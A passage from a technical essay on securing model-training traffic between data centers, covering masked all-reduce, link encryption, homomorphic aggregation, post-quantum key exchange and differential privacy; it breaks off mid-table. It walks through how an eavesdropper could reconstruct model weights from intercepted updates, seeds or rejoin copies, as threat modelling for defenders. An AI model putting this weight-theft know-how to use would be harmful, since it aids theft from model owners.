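The sites can also use pairwise masks in a ring, by masking their updates and then running the ordinary all-reduce on the masked numbers. Suppose A sends to B, B to C and C to A, and the sum for the first coordinate of step 1 starts at B. B sends its masked value, 14, to C. C adds 61 and sends 75 to A. A adds 31 and gets 106, which is 6 modulo 100.

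An eavesdropper learns nothing from the 14 or the 75, because each still contains masks shared with a site that has not yet added its part. A's part was the last, so the 6 is the sum with no masks left in it. A then passes it to B, and B passes it to C, so all three have it. In general, the first half of a ring all-reduce carries masked numbers, and the second half carries the finished sum unmasked.

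As in an unmasked ring, each link carries every finished piece except the one its receiving site completed, which amounts to (n − 1)/n of the aggregate, or 75 percent for four sites. In the example, the 6 never crosses the link from C to A. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' diagram of a four-GPU ring, GPU 0 likewise forwards pieces 1, 0 and 3 but not piece 2, which its neighbor already has.

Masks do help hide the missing piece, because they make the partial sum that would otherwise approximate it look random. However, each link lacks a different piece, so tapping a second link supplies the one missing from the first. With only two sites, reading both directions is enough.

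An eavesdropper who taps only one link of a four-site ring can still follow three quarters of the weights exactly, because AdamW and most other optimizers update each weight independently. Many runs also shrink the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit. That length depends on every coordinate, but three quarters of them are enough to estimate it well. The missing quarter is scattered through the whole model, because the software splits the gradient into blocks of perhaps 25 megabytes and sums each block separately. A model missing a quarter of every layer probably wouldn't work, so tapping a second link would be worthwhile.

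Self-masks would make the finished pieces unreadable to the eavesdropper, but also to the sites. The sites would then have to send one another what they need to remove the masks, and if they encrypted that with a key the eavesdropper lacks, they would in effect be encrypting the sum.

In other layouts, a single link carries even more. In a simple tree, partial sums travel up to one machine and the total travels back down, so every downward link carries the whole aggregate. Some training software divides the weights among the machines instead of keeping a full copy of the model in each place, and the machines send one another the current values when they need them. An owner who spread the weights across sites this way would be sending the model itself over the link at every step, and masking the gradients would not hide it.

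### What the eavesdropper still lacks

The sums show how the weights move but not where they started. In the example, someone who knows both sums and the learning rate can tell that the weights changed by (−0.1, −0.3) overall, but can't work out the model's weights without the starting point (5, 4).

Starting weights are often easy to get. If the run continues from a published model, they are already public. If it starts from scratch, they are random numbers that one machine may send to all the others. In PyTorch, the most widely used training software, the standard tool for data parallelism begins by broadcasting the model's full state from one process to the rest so that all copies match. An eavesdropper listening at that moment gets the starting weights. One who arrives later could guess the random seed, if the programmers chose a simple one, and check each guess by testing whether the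 resulting model predicts text.

An eavesdropper who starts from the wrong weights may still get closer to the right ones over time. If they apply the correct AdamW steps, only weight decay changes the error, multiplying it by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Bergsma and colleagues give 0.1 as the typical value of λ. If the learning rate averages 0.0003, the error shrinks by 0.003 percent per step, and about 5 percent of it is left after 100,000 steps. With an average of 0.0001, 37 percent is left, so how much this helps the eavesdropper depends heavily on the settings. Some runs also exempt certain weights from decay, and the error in those weights never shrinks.

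By the same calculation, an eavesdropper who starts listening late can still reconstruct much of the final model, provided that enough of the run is left. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, by Wang and Aitchison (2024), describes the weights as a moving average over roughly the last 1/(ηλ) updates, which is about 33,000 steps at a learning rate η of 0.0003 and a weight decay λ of 0.1. Updates much older than that have little effect on the weights. The optimizer's own running averages take even fewer steps to recover. With common settings, the average of the gradients, m, covers about ten steps, and the average of their squares, v, covers between twenty and a thousand, so both soon consist almost entirely of gradients that the eavesdropper has read.

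The eavesdropper gets no such help with DiLoCo, because weight decay happens inside each site and the update already includes its effect. The outer optimizer only adds up changes, so an error in the starting weights stays the same size to the end. A missed round also leaves a permanent error. In the example, someone who missed the first sum would end up with (5.1, 3.8) instead of (4.9, 3.7). Checkmate has to restart training from its copy, so one lost packet makes the copy useless, but a thief can tolerate small errors. It is unclear how many missed rounds would ruin a stolen language model, and the number probably depends on when they happen.

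The eavesdropper also has to know the optimizer's settings, especially how the learning rate changes during the run. These are usually easy to guess. Bergsma and colleagues list GPT-3, Chinchilla, Llama and Llama 2 among the many models trained with the same schedule, a short warmup followed by a gradual decline to a tenth of the peak rate. An eavesdropper can try the common schedules on the recorded updates and keep the one that produces the best model.

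### When a site rejoins

An eavesdropper can fill most of these gaps at once when a site rejoins after a long failure, because the site copies the current weights and the inner optimizer's memory from a healthy site. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the returning group stores the fragments that the syncer sends out during the copy, then applies them to catch up, and an eavesdropper on that link can do the same.

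With the copy, the eavesdropper no longer needs the starting weights or any of the earlier rounds, and has the pieces it could not get by watching one link of a ring. The copy leaves out the learning rate and the outer optimizer's momentum, which the syncer keeps, but the eavesdropper needs them only to follow the run from that point on. Even without them, the eavesdropper has a working model as good as the run has produced so far.

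A training run may send full copies of the model often. As Douillard points out, Decoupled DiLoCo can use idle machines wherever they are. In experiments that imitated a daily cycle of spare capacity, the run always had at least four groups of machines and temporarily grew to as many as sixteen. Each group that joins first needs a copy of the model, so an owner who trains this way over unencrypted links would regularly send out the entire model.

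### What the masks still hide

The only thing pairwise masks hide from this eavesdropper is which site contributed what. They do that well even with two sites. Each site can subtract its own update from the sum to learn the other's, but an outsider knows neither update and can't separate them. The outsider still learns whatever the sum reveals about the training records.

Even the secrecy of each site's contribution depends on what is sent alongside the masked vector. In Decoupled DiLoCo, every group reports at each step how many steps it has taken and how much text it has processed, and the syncer uses these counts to weight the group's update. If the counts are sent in the clear, an eavesdropper can see how much work each site is doing and how heavily its update is weighted. Bonawitz and colleagues' rule avoids this because the server needs only the total number of records, so the phones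 can mask their counts along with their gradients.

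## Encryption that hides the sum as well

Anyone who can read the sum of the updates can track the model's weights, so a company that worries about eavesdroppers has to hide the sum too. Link encryption is the usual way to do this. It encrypts everything that two endpoints send each other, including updates, aggregates and full copies of the model for sites that are rejoining. A less common way is to design the masks so that one stays on the sum, which lets a device on the path add up the updates without learning anything about them.

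### Encrypting the link

MACsec and IPsec are the two standard forms of link encryption between data centers. Both usually rely on AES, a cipher that turns a secret key and a block of input into output that looks random to anyone without the key. The sender numbers each packet, runs that number and a counter through AES to produce a long string of random-looking bits, and combines those bits with the data. The receiver has the same key, so it can produce the same bits and remove them. The sender also attaches a 16-byte tag computed from the encrypted data and the key. If anyone changes a bit on the way, the tag no longer matches and the receiver discards the packet.

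Encryption in effect gives every packet its own mask, much like the mask on an update in secure aggregation, but these masks don't cancel each other out. Only the key removes them, so adding up intercepted packets doesn't help an eavesdropper.

MACsec works on Ethernet frames, the units of data that network devices pass to their direct neighbors. It leaves the hardware addresses of the two devices readable, adds a short header with the packet number, and encrypts the rest, including any internet addresses inside. The header and authentication tag add at most 32 bytes, which is 2 percent of a 1,500-byte frame and 0.4 percent of the 9,000-byte frames that many data centers use. The protection covers only one hop, so a router at the end of the hop decrypts the frame, decides where to send it, and encrypts it again with a different key.

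In IPsec's tunnel mode, a gateway at one site encrypts each whole internet packet, including its original addresses, and puts it inside a new packet addressed to the gateway at the other site. Routers between the sites can read the gateways' addresses but not the packet inside. This adds 50 to 60 bytes per packet with common settings.

Neither method hides how much data the sites send, or when. If a site sends 24 gigabytes every few minutes, an eavesdropper can guess that the model has about 12 billion weights at 16 bits each. When a site rejoins after a long failure, the eavesdropper sees an extra burst about three times the size of the model. An owner could hide these patterns by filling the line with dummy data whenever there is nothing to send. This adds little traffic on a line that training already keeps nearly full.

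Encryption can keep up with a fast line. Manufacturers have sold equipment for several years that runs MACsec at full speed on 400-gigabit ports. A sender must never use a packet number twice with the same key, and at that speed 1,500-byte frames use up the 32-bit numbers in about two minutes, so the standard now also allows 64-bit numbers. Ordinary processors are fast too. Chrapek and colleagues generated and added AES-based masks at 9 gigabytes per second on one core of a 2016 server processor. Three such cores could mask the 198 gigabits per second that data parallelism needed in Google's simulations. Computing the tags takes more work, but processors can still keep up.

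Large operators already encrypt these links. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that American and British intelligence agencies had been copying traffic from private lines between Google's and Yahoo's data centers, and both companies then hurried to encrypt those lines. Microsoft now says it applies MACsec to Azure traffic between data centers. Amazon says it encrypts traffic between its data centers before it leaves Amazon's buildings, and Google says it encrypts and authenticates traffic that leaves the physical boundaries it controls. These statements cover whole networks, and none describes a particular training run. The operator also holds the keys, so a company that rents its machines and doesn't trust the operator's network would have to add its own encryption.

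### Switches that add numbers they cannot read

Some network switches can do part of an all-reduce. Each machine sends its vector to the switch, which adds the vectors and sends back the total. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier work in which this cut the delay by a factor of 3 to 18 and made whole applications 1.5 to 5.5 times as fast. It also reduces traffic when there are more than two sites. In a ring of eight sites, each site sends 1.75 times the length of its update, but with a switch that adds the vectors, it sends the update only once.

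Link encryption such as MACsec or IPsec prevents a switch from usefully adding two packets. The owner could give the switch the keys, but then anyone who controls the switch could read the updates. Networks also choose routes dynamically, so the owner would have to give the keys to every device that might handle the traffic.

HEAR, built by Chrapek and colleagues, uses homomorphic encryption, in which combining two encrypted values gives an encryption of the combined value. Most such schemes are impractical here because they enlarge the data too much. Some of the classic ones at least double its size, which cancels out what the switch saves. Schemes that allow arbitrary calculations have increased the size of single bits by a factor of 10,000. HEAR needs only addition, so a mask is enough, and a masked integer takes up no more space than the original.

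Number the machines from 0 to P − 1. Each machine i picks a secret starting key and shares it with a neighbor, except that machine 0 shares its starting key with everyone. Machine 0 also sends all the others a common random number and two further keys. From these, the machines use AES to compute masks. Write Fᵢ[j] for the mask that belongs to machine i at position j of the vector. To send its number xᵢ[j], machine i adds its own mask and subtracts the next machine's:

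cᵢ[j] = xᵢ[j] + Fᵢ[j] − Fᵢ₊₁[j]  (mod 2ᵇ)

Here b is the number of bits in each integer. The last machine has no next machine, so it only adds its own mask. When a switch adds up all the messages, every mask except F₀ is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the true sum plus F₀[j]. Every machine knows machine 0's key and can subtract F₀[j]. Before the next all-reduce, every machine runs the common random number through AES to get a new one, which gives fresh masks without further messages.

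Chrapek and colleagues give a small example with 4-bit integers, so all arithmetic is modulo 16. Two machines, A and B, each have two numbers to add.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 1, 5 | 3, 8 |
| Adds its own mask | 2, 1 | 1, 7 |
| Subtracts the next machine's mask | 1, 7 | none |
| Sends | 2, 15 | 4, 15 |

The switch adds the messages and gets 6 and 30, which are 6 and 14 modulo 16. A and B subtract A's mask, (2, 1), and get the correct sums, 4 and 13. An eavesdropper who sees 6 and 14 can't work out the sums without the mask.

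HEAR also protects the sum in a ring all-reduce, where pairwise masks have all cancelled by the second half. With HEAR, F₀ still masks the finished sum, so an eavesdropper learns nothing from the numbers on any link, even without a switch to do the adding.

For integers, HEAR's guarantee is as strong as that of ordinary encryption. Even an adversary who can choose some of the numbers that the machines encrypt, and see the encrypted results, learns nothing about the rest. But the guarantee assumes that the machines trust one another. Machine 1 holds both of the starting keys behind machine 0's mask, so if it could see machine 0's message, it could read machine 0's update. This would matter to a group of hospitals, though not to a company that owns all its sites.

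The chain of masks also breaks if a machine drops out, because its neighbor's masks no longer cancel. Chrapek and colleagues describe a simpler version that would cope better, but they set it aside as too slow. In that version, every machine knows all the keys and adds only its own mask, and whoever receives the sum subtracts all of the masks. Decrypting one sum therefore requires generating one mask per machine, which is a lot of work for a thousand machines but very little for eight sites. A coordinator could add up whichever updates had arrived and send back the masked total with a list of contributors, and each site would subtract those contributors' masks. A site that sends a changed update after a failure would need a new mask, because subtracting one message from another with the same mask reveals the difference between the two updates.

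### What HEAR costs

Chrapek and colleagues tested HEAR on Piz Daint, a Swiss supercomputer with a 100-gigabit network, using up to 1,152 processes on 32 machines. They summed integers in 16-megabyte messages. HEAR peaked at 9.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 11.1 for the supercomputer's standard software, and maintained about 80 percent of the standard software's throughput as they added machines. It performs this well partly because it encrypts one block of data while the network sums another.

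They also simulated one step of training for four models. Three, including GPT-3, slowed by 3 to 17.5 percent. ResNet-152, an image recognition network, slowed by 31 percent because all its communication is all-reduce operations. Chrapek and colleagues regard training as a worst case for HEAR, and they expect that specialized hardware could overlap the extra work with the computing. The slowdown should matter even less between distant sites, because a single core masks 9 gigabytes per second, about 14 times the speed of a 5-gigabit line.

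The simulated training runs used 32-bit floating-point numbers, though, and HEAR's protection is much weaker for those. A floating-point number has an exponent that sets its scale, and adding different masks to two numbers would leave them misaligned. HEAR therefore uses multiplication. At each position of the vector, all the machines multiply their numbers by the same secret factor, then divide the sum by it. Suppose the factor is 1.5 and two machines have the numbers 2 and 6. They send 3 and 9, the switch adds these to get 12, and dividing by 1.5 gives 8.

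Someone who sees the 3 and the 9 can tell that the second number is three times the first. If they also know that the first machine's number was 2, they can work out the factor, and from it the other machine's number and the sum. Some gradient values are easy to guess. For example, weights for words missing from a site's batch have gradients of exactly zero, and HEAR sends a zero as the smallest number its format allows. An eavesdropper who saw that number next to an ordinary value at the same position could guess that it stands for zero and use it to uncover the rest.

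Chrapek and colleagues acknowledge that this form of addition doesn't hide when two machines have the same value, and they claim security only against a weaker adversary. Their calculations cover a different leak, from the digits of the numbers. Multiplying by a random factor doesn't make all results equally likely, so the best guess at a number's digits succeeds about three times as often as a blind one. This hardly matters, because the best guess still succeeds only once in 2.8 million tries. The shared factor seems a far more serious problem for training. Chrapek and colleagues also offer a second method that gives each machine its own factor, but it loses precision and works only for numbers in a small range.

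An owner can avoid this problem by first converting the updates to integers, as the sites do in secure aggregation, with the same decisions about ranges and rounding. Integers would also require no changes to the switch. HEAR's floating-point format has its own rules for exponents, so a switch would need either new hardware or software that imitates it.

Masks don't stop anyone from altering the numbers. If someone on the path changes the 6 in the example to a 7, A and B get 5 instead of 4 and have no way of noticing. MACsec and IPsec prevent this with their tags, but a tag on a single packet is no use once a switch has added that packet to others. HEAR would need tags that can be added too. Each machine would send, with every masked number c, a tag

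t = (s − c) / Z  (mod p)

where s is a secret number that the machines use only once, Z is a secret that they all share, and p is a large prime. The switch adds up the masked numbers and, separately, the tags. The machines then check that the total of the masked numbers, plus Z times the total of the tags, equals the total of the s values. Take the first column of the example, where A sends 2 and B sends 4. If Z is 3 and the s values are 8 and 13, the tags are 2 and 3. The totals are 6 and 5, and 6 + 3 × 5 is 21, which equals 8 + 13. If someone has turned the 6 into a 7, the check gives 22 and fails.

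Every number needs its own tag, which adds to the traffic. Chrapek and colleagues estimate that with a 64-bit prime, the tags could add more than 200 percent, so 32-bit numbers would take up at least three times the space. A MACsec tag covers a whole frame and adds about 1 percent. Chrapek and colleagues also know of no tags of this kind for floating-point numbers.

*DPAR* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases its all-reduce on differential privacy instead. The sites can remove HEAR's last mask with a key, but the noise that provides differential privacy has to stay in the result, so the sites train on a slightly wrong sum. An eavesdropper can apply that sum just as the sites do, so an owner who wants to keep the model secret would still have to encrypt the traffic.

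### When masks add something to link encryption

If a company owns every device that handles its unencrypted data, MACsec or IPsec already hides from outsiders everything that HEAR would hide. Masks are useful when a device the company doesn't trust has to compute the sum. That device could be a switch in a carrier's building or a coordinator on rented machines, like the cloud coordinator in Luo and colleagues' design for universities.

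In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, the coordinator learns the sum. With HEAR's masks it wouldn't, because it has no keys. It could add the updates up and send back the masked total, but it couldn't do anything more complicated, such as running DiLoCo's outer optimizer. The sites would have to run that themselves, which they can, since each of them gets the true sum. (It is much harder to have a machine train a model whose weights it can't read.)

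For eight sites, a device that adds the numbers cuts the traffic each site sends by 43 percent. But tagging every number at least triples the length of what each site sends, so sites that want tags would be better off with an ordinary ring and IPsec. A sensible compromise is to send masked numbers inside an encrypted connection that ends at the device. The connection's tags catch tampering on the line, and the masks keep the device from reading anything. The only remaining danger is that the device might add wrongly.

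### How each protection fails

Each method protects against a different set of attackers.

| What goes wrong | MACsec on each hop | IPsec from site to site | HEAR with integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder gets into a site | Reads everything | Reads everything | Reads everything |
| An intruder controls a router on the path | Reads everything that passes through | Sees only ciphertext | Sees only masked numbers |
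| A thief copies the long-term keys | Can read old recordings if the operator set the keys by hand | Can pose as a gateway, but can't read old recordings | Can read new traffic and probably old recordings |
| Someone breaks the key exchange years later | Recordings stay safe if the operator set the keys by hand | Can read old recordings | Depends on how the machines shared their keys |

The second row matters to anyone who leases capacity. Unlike equipment that only amplifies the light in a fiber, a router has to decrypt MACsec frames to forward them, so the updates are briefly unprotected in its memory. An owner who doesn't control every router on the path needs IPsec or something like it between the sites.

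The last two rows show a trade-off. An operator can set up MACsec by installing the same long-term key on both devices, which then use it to encrypt the short-lived keys they send each other. This involves no public-key mathematics that an attacker could break. But an eavesdropper who has recorded everything and later steals the long-term key can decrypt the short-lived keys, and then the traffic. IPsec gateways usually agree on fresh secrets by Diffie-Hellman, the same kind of exchange that sites use for pairwise masks, and delete those secrets after use. They use their long-term keys only to prove their identity, so a thief who steals those keys can impersonate the gateways from then on but can't decrypt past traffic.

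HEAR's keys last as long as the group of machines that share them, so a thief who copies them can compute every later mask. If the machines use AES to update the common random number, as Chrapek and colleagues suggest, the thief can probably compute the earlier masks too, because anyone with the key can run AES backward.

### Recorded traffic and the findings of December 2026

An eavesdropper who can't read the traffic today can store it for later. The recording includes the public values gᵃ and gᵇ from each Diffie-Hellman exchange. If someone later finds a way to compute a from gᵃ, the eavesdropper can use it to recover the shared secret and decrypt everything that depended on it. This works even if AES is still secure, because the eavesdropper has the key.

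At 0.84 gigabits per second, a three-month run produces about 800 terabytes of traffic, which fits on a few dozen large hard disks. The attacker may not need to decrypt much of it. Gateways can agree on new secrets every hour, so reading a whole run might mean breaking thousands of exchanges. But the size of the traffic is visible, and an attacker who can break only one exchange would choose the one that covers the last burst from a site rejoining the run, because that burst contains a full copy of the model. Where a coordinator sends out new weights, breaking the exchange for almost any hour near the end of the run would be enough.

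Until recently, the main reason to expect such a break was the prospect of large quantum computers, which could solve the mathematical problems behind Diffie-Hellman and RSA, another widely used public-key method. AI provided a second reason in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they have been there from the start. The companies did not name the algorithms in the statement and are keeping their methods secret. They had already told the US government, and they say the public faces no immediate threat.

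Three days earlier, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, had responded by urging operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In a milder statement with two other agencies, the NSA wrote that the discoveries do not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The agency also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

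Outsiders have tried to work out what the companies found. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, starts from the NSA's list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. The list includes most elliptic curves, the mathematical groups that nearly all modern Diffie-Hellman exchanges use, but leaves out RSA and two large curves, P-384 and P-521. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, infers that 256-bit curves, P-256 and X25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. These curves protect most connections that don't yet use post-quantum methods. If Valsorda is right, recordings of those connections could become readable much sooner than anyone had planned for.

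The evidence for this is indirect. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance doesn't say anyone has broken or weakened the listed algorithms, and that the US government doesn't currently approve any of them for its national security systems. The NSA might have listed them for that reason alone. Another hint comes from *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), which reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, meaning that an attack takes less effort than expected, even if it still requires far too much computation to carry out.

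In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the security researcher Steven Bellovin also concludes that some curves are probably no longer strong enough. He takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring large numbers. But he doubts that most people need to worry about recorded traffic because, unlike the NSA, which has secrets to keep for 75 years, few of them would mind if a stranger read their shopping history in 2100.

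A model's weights fall somewhere in between. Their commercial value probably fades within a few years, as better models replace them, so an owner would mainly fear a break that comes soon. The December findings raise that possibility. But medical notes or private messages in the training data can stay sensitive for as long as the people in them live, and an eavesdropper who decrypts the updates may be able to recover some of that text.

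### Moving to post-quantum key exchange

Whichever curve the companies weakened, the remedy is to switch to post-quantum encryption. The US standards institute, NIST, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. With ML-KEM, the one that replaces Diffie-Hellman, one side publishes a key, and the other uses it to encrypt a random secret and sends back the result. Anthropic and OpenAI state that their findings don't affect these standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies are moving their own systems to the standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, starting with the most critical.

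Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which run many of the data centers that such training would use, backed a faster transition in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Official deadlines are more relaxed, with a June 2026 executive order giving US agencies until 2030 to change the key exchange in their most important systems and until 2035 to finish the transition. NIST plans to publish a faster timetable for retiring the older methods, according to Soghoian.

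The change adds almost no traffic to a link between two sites, since one exchange with the middle-sized version of ML-KEM takes about 2.3 kilobytes. The hard part is replacing old equipment and software. Key exchange should come first, because later upgrades can't protect traffic recorded today. Signatures, which the gateways use to prove who they are, can follow. A forged signature lets an attacker pose as a gateway from then on, but it doesn't unlock past recordings.

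There are doubts about ML-KEM too. It is based on structured lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and on November 30 Anthropic published results about the mathematics of such lattices. Matishak and Martin quote the company as saying that the results have no practical consequences but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Bellovin also considers them interesting but of little immediate relevance, and Anthropic states that they are unrelated to the weaknesses it disclosed in December. As a precaution, many systems run ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve exchange together and mix the two secrets, so that an attacker has to break both. If X25519 turns out to be weak, that mixture is only about as strong as ML-KEM. Unlike the wider internet, a company with a handful of sites can also carry a random key to each site by hand and mix that in, which protects the recordings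 as long as nobody steals the key.

Pairwise masks need the same upgrade, because the sites derive them from Diffie-Hellman secrets. An attacker who can break that exchange can regenerate the pairwise masks, and can also decrypt the shares that the sites send one another and use them to rebuild the self-masks. If the sites run secure aggregation inside IPsec and use the same curve for both, a mathematical advance that breaks that curve defeats both layers, so the masks don't work as a backup for the encryption.

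Replacing the key exchange is slightly more awkward here. With Diffie-Hellman, each site publishes one number that every other site can combine with its own secret. With ML-KEM, one site in each pair has to send the other a separate message of about 1.1 kilobytes. Eight sites form 28 pairs, so these messages total about 30 kilobytes. A thousand phones form almost half a million pairs, so the server would have to forward more than 500 megabytes before any phone had sent an update.

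## How differential privacy adds noise, and which links carry it

Differential privacy adds random noise chosen so that training updates reveal little about any one training record. If the sites add the noise before sending, an eavesdropper who records the encrypted traffic and later decrypts it gets only the noisy updates, and no key can remove the noise. But many systems add the noise only after the updates have crossed the link, so the decrypted traffic contains the updates without it. Either way, the noise protects the training records but not the model's weights.

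### What epsilon and delta bound

Take two datasets, d and d′, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call a randomized computation M (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

The mechanism M can be a single training step or a whole run. Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely one record can make any result. The limit is a factor of about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 7.4 at ε = 2, and almost 3,000 at ε = 8.

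Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain medical note was in the training data. If ε is 2 and we ignore δ, the result can't raise the attacker's estimate above 88 percent. An attacker who started at 1 percent can't get above 7 percent. These limits hold even if the attacker knows every other record.

Delta (δ) allows for results that break the limit. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, describes the worst case, a computation that, with probability δ, produces a result that proves the record was in the data. With n records, an attacker could expect to identify δn of them this way, so the usual advice is to make δ much smaller than 1/n. Gaussian noise, the bell-shaped kind that most training uses, doesn't fail so abruptly, and its δ can be made as small as desired by accepting a larger ε.

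The guarantee also holds whatever people later do with the result, as long as they don't go back to the records. This property, called post-processing, explains why differential privacy is so convenient and why it can't keep a model secret.

### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD, the method Abadi and colleagues developed, limits each record's influence at every training step. They rejected the alternative of training normally and then adding noise to the finished weights, because nobody can tightly bound how far one record might have moved those weights, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

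A step starts by drawing a random batch. Each of the N training examples gets in with probability q = L/N, so the batch has L examples on average. The software computes a separate gradient g for each example and clips it to a maximum length C:

ḡ = g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

It then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, where σ is the noise multiplier, and divides by L. The optimizer uses the result like any other gradient.

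Suppose the clipping limit C is 5 and a batch has two examples with gradients (6, 8) and (1, 2). The first has length 10, so clipping halves it to (3, 4). The second is shorter than 5, so it stays the same, and the sum is (4, 6). With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of 5 and might be −3.1 and 4.4, which changes the sum to (0.9, 10.4). That would be useless for training, but the noise doesn't grow with the batch, so it has little effect when the batch is large.

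Ordinary training often clips gradients too, but usually after averaging, which doesn't limit how much of the average comes from one example. Dividing by L rather than by the actual number of examples drawn also matters, because the actual number depends on the records and would affect the result without any noise to hide it. The groups of machines in Decoupled DiLoCo report exactly how much text they have processed. For the same reason, a site would have to report a fixed or noisy figure instead.

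### Adding up the privacy loss

Each step reveals a little more about the same records. The simplest way to estimate the total privacy loss is to add up the epsilons and deltas of all the steps, but this greatly overstates it.

For a result o, the privacy loss is the logarithm of Pr[M(d) = o] / Pr[M(d′) = o], which measures how strongly o is evidence for one dataset over the other. Because the noise is random, one step may give evidence that the record is present and the next that it is absent, so a large total loss is unlikely. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, which computes statistics of the loss, called moments, that can be added across steps. It then converts the total into an ε for the owner's chosen δ.

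The calculation also counts the privacy gained from random sampling, since a step reveals nothing about a record that isn't in its batch. With σ = 4, batches of 1 percent of the data and δ = 0.00001, the moments accountant gives ε = 1.26 after 10,000 steps, while the best earlier method gave 9.34. After 40,000 steps the figures are 2.55 and 24.22, so with the moments accountant, four times as much training only about doubles ε.

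Random sampling strengthens the privacy guarantee only if the software draws its batches as the proof assumes. Abadi and colleagues shuffled the data and cut it into batches for speed, then analyzed the run as if they had drawn each example independently. DP-FTRL methods do not need random sampling. They add noise at each step that cancels part of the noise from earlier steps.

### What counts as one record

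An epsilon is hard to interpret without knowing the privacy unit, which is what counts as "one record". *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with a billion weights that Google trained with DP-SGD from the start. The model's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ with a noise multiplier of 0.614, and the privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

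A sequence may not match a document, because Google's software packs several short documents into one sequence and splits long ones across several. It also samples some documents repeatedly, up to seven times in the worst case, and each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee. *How to DP-fy ML* gives a general rule that converts an (ε, δ) guarantee for one unit into a (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) guarantee for k units. For a short document that appears twice, ε is 4. For one that appears seven times, ε is 14 and δ is about 0.0009, which is almost no guarantee because e¹⁴ is 1.2 million. The rule is pessimistic, so the real protection is probably better, but the published epsilon doesn't apply to a repeated document.

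A unit larger than one sequence may suit the owner better, such as everything one person wrote or a site's whole dataset. If the unit is the whole dataset, the site's entire update counts as one contribution and needs clipping as a whole. Only the whole-dataset unit hides what kind of data a site has. If the unit is a sequence, an update may still show that a site trains on medical notes, because removing any one note wouldn't change that fact.

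### Four sites and three places for the noise

Suppose four sites each clip their sequences' gradients to length 1 and sum them, and the owner wants a noise multiplier of 4 on the total. The noise then needs a standard deviation of 4 in every coordinate, or a variance of 16. Variance is easier to work with because the variances of independent noises add.

The coordinator can add all the noise after summing the sites' uploads. This is central differential privacy. It uses no more noise than necessary, but the uploads cross the link without any. The privacy guarantee covers only data that has already had noise added, so it doesn't protect the uploads from someone who reads them in transit. *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (2024) lists this as one of the main drawbacks of central differential privacy when several organizations train together. Systems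 of this kind need encryption on the link. For example, *ULDP-FL* (2023), a framework for training across hospitals or companies, uses noise to protect people's records in the final model and relies on TLS, the encryption that web browsers use, to protect the traffic from third parties.

An owner can end up in this position without choosing it. Opacus, Meta's library for differentially private training in PyTorch, adds noise on the first machine only, before the all-reduce. Opacus' *ddp tutorial* explains that this simplifies the calculations. The aggregate has the right amount of noise, and the approach is harmless inside one building. But if the four machines were four sites, three would send clean sums. In a ring, the link into the first site would carry only clean partial sums during the first half of the all-reduce.

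The second option is for every site to add the full variance of 16 before it sends anything. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DPDL*, take this approach for machines that train together without a coordinator, because an eavesdropper might intercept gradients and reconstruct the data from them. *Private Non-Convex Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (2022) defines the matching guarantee for organizations. Everything a site sends during the whole run, taken together, must be differentially private, even against someone who has all the other sites' messages and data. *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (2021) points out that the final model then has the same protection through post-processing.

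DP-SGD also works with DiLoCo. If each site uses it for local steps, the weight change the site sends is computed entirely from noisy gradients, so the privacy guarantee covers that change too. The privacy accountant has to count every local step, including those between exchanges.

The aggregate is noisier as a result, since four variances of 16 add up to 64. *Multi-Central Differential Privacy* (2020) explains that this is unavoidable because each participant has to distort its own data as much as a trusted coordinator would distort the whole sum. With n participants, the noise in the sum therefore has √n times the standard deviation it would have with a trusted coordinator, which is a factor of about 32 for a thousand phones but only 2 for four data centers.

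Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon (2025) look for a middle course in *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation*. They assume that the parties encrypt their messages but that an attacker reads some of them, and they define "Eavesdrop DP" as a guarantee against an attacker who has only those messages. If the attacker reads every message, each site must add the full noise, as in the second option.

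In the third option, each site adds a quarter of the noise, with a variance of 4, and secure aggregation hides the individual updates. The noise in the sum then has a variance of 16, as it would with a trusted coordinator, but nobody has to see an update without noise.

The protection for a single exchange can be expressed as an epsilon. Sedimo and colleagues give a standard formula for Gaussian noise, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ·ln(1/δ)), where ρ is C² divided by twice the noise variance. The epsilons in the table use δ = 0.00001 and are not lowered to account for random sampling.

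| Who adds the noise | Variance on each site's update | Variance in the sum | ε for a record, against someone who reads its site's update |
|---|---|---|---|
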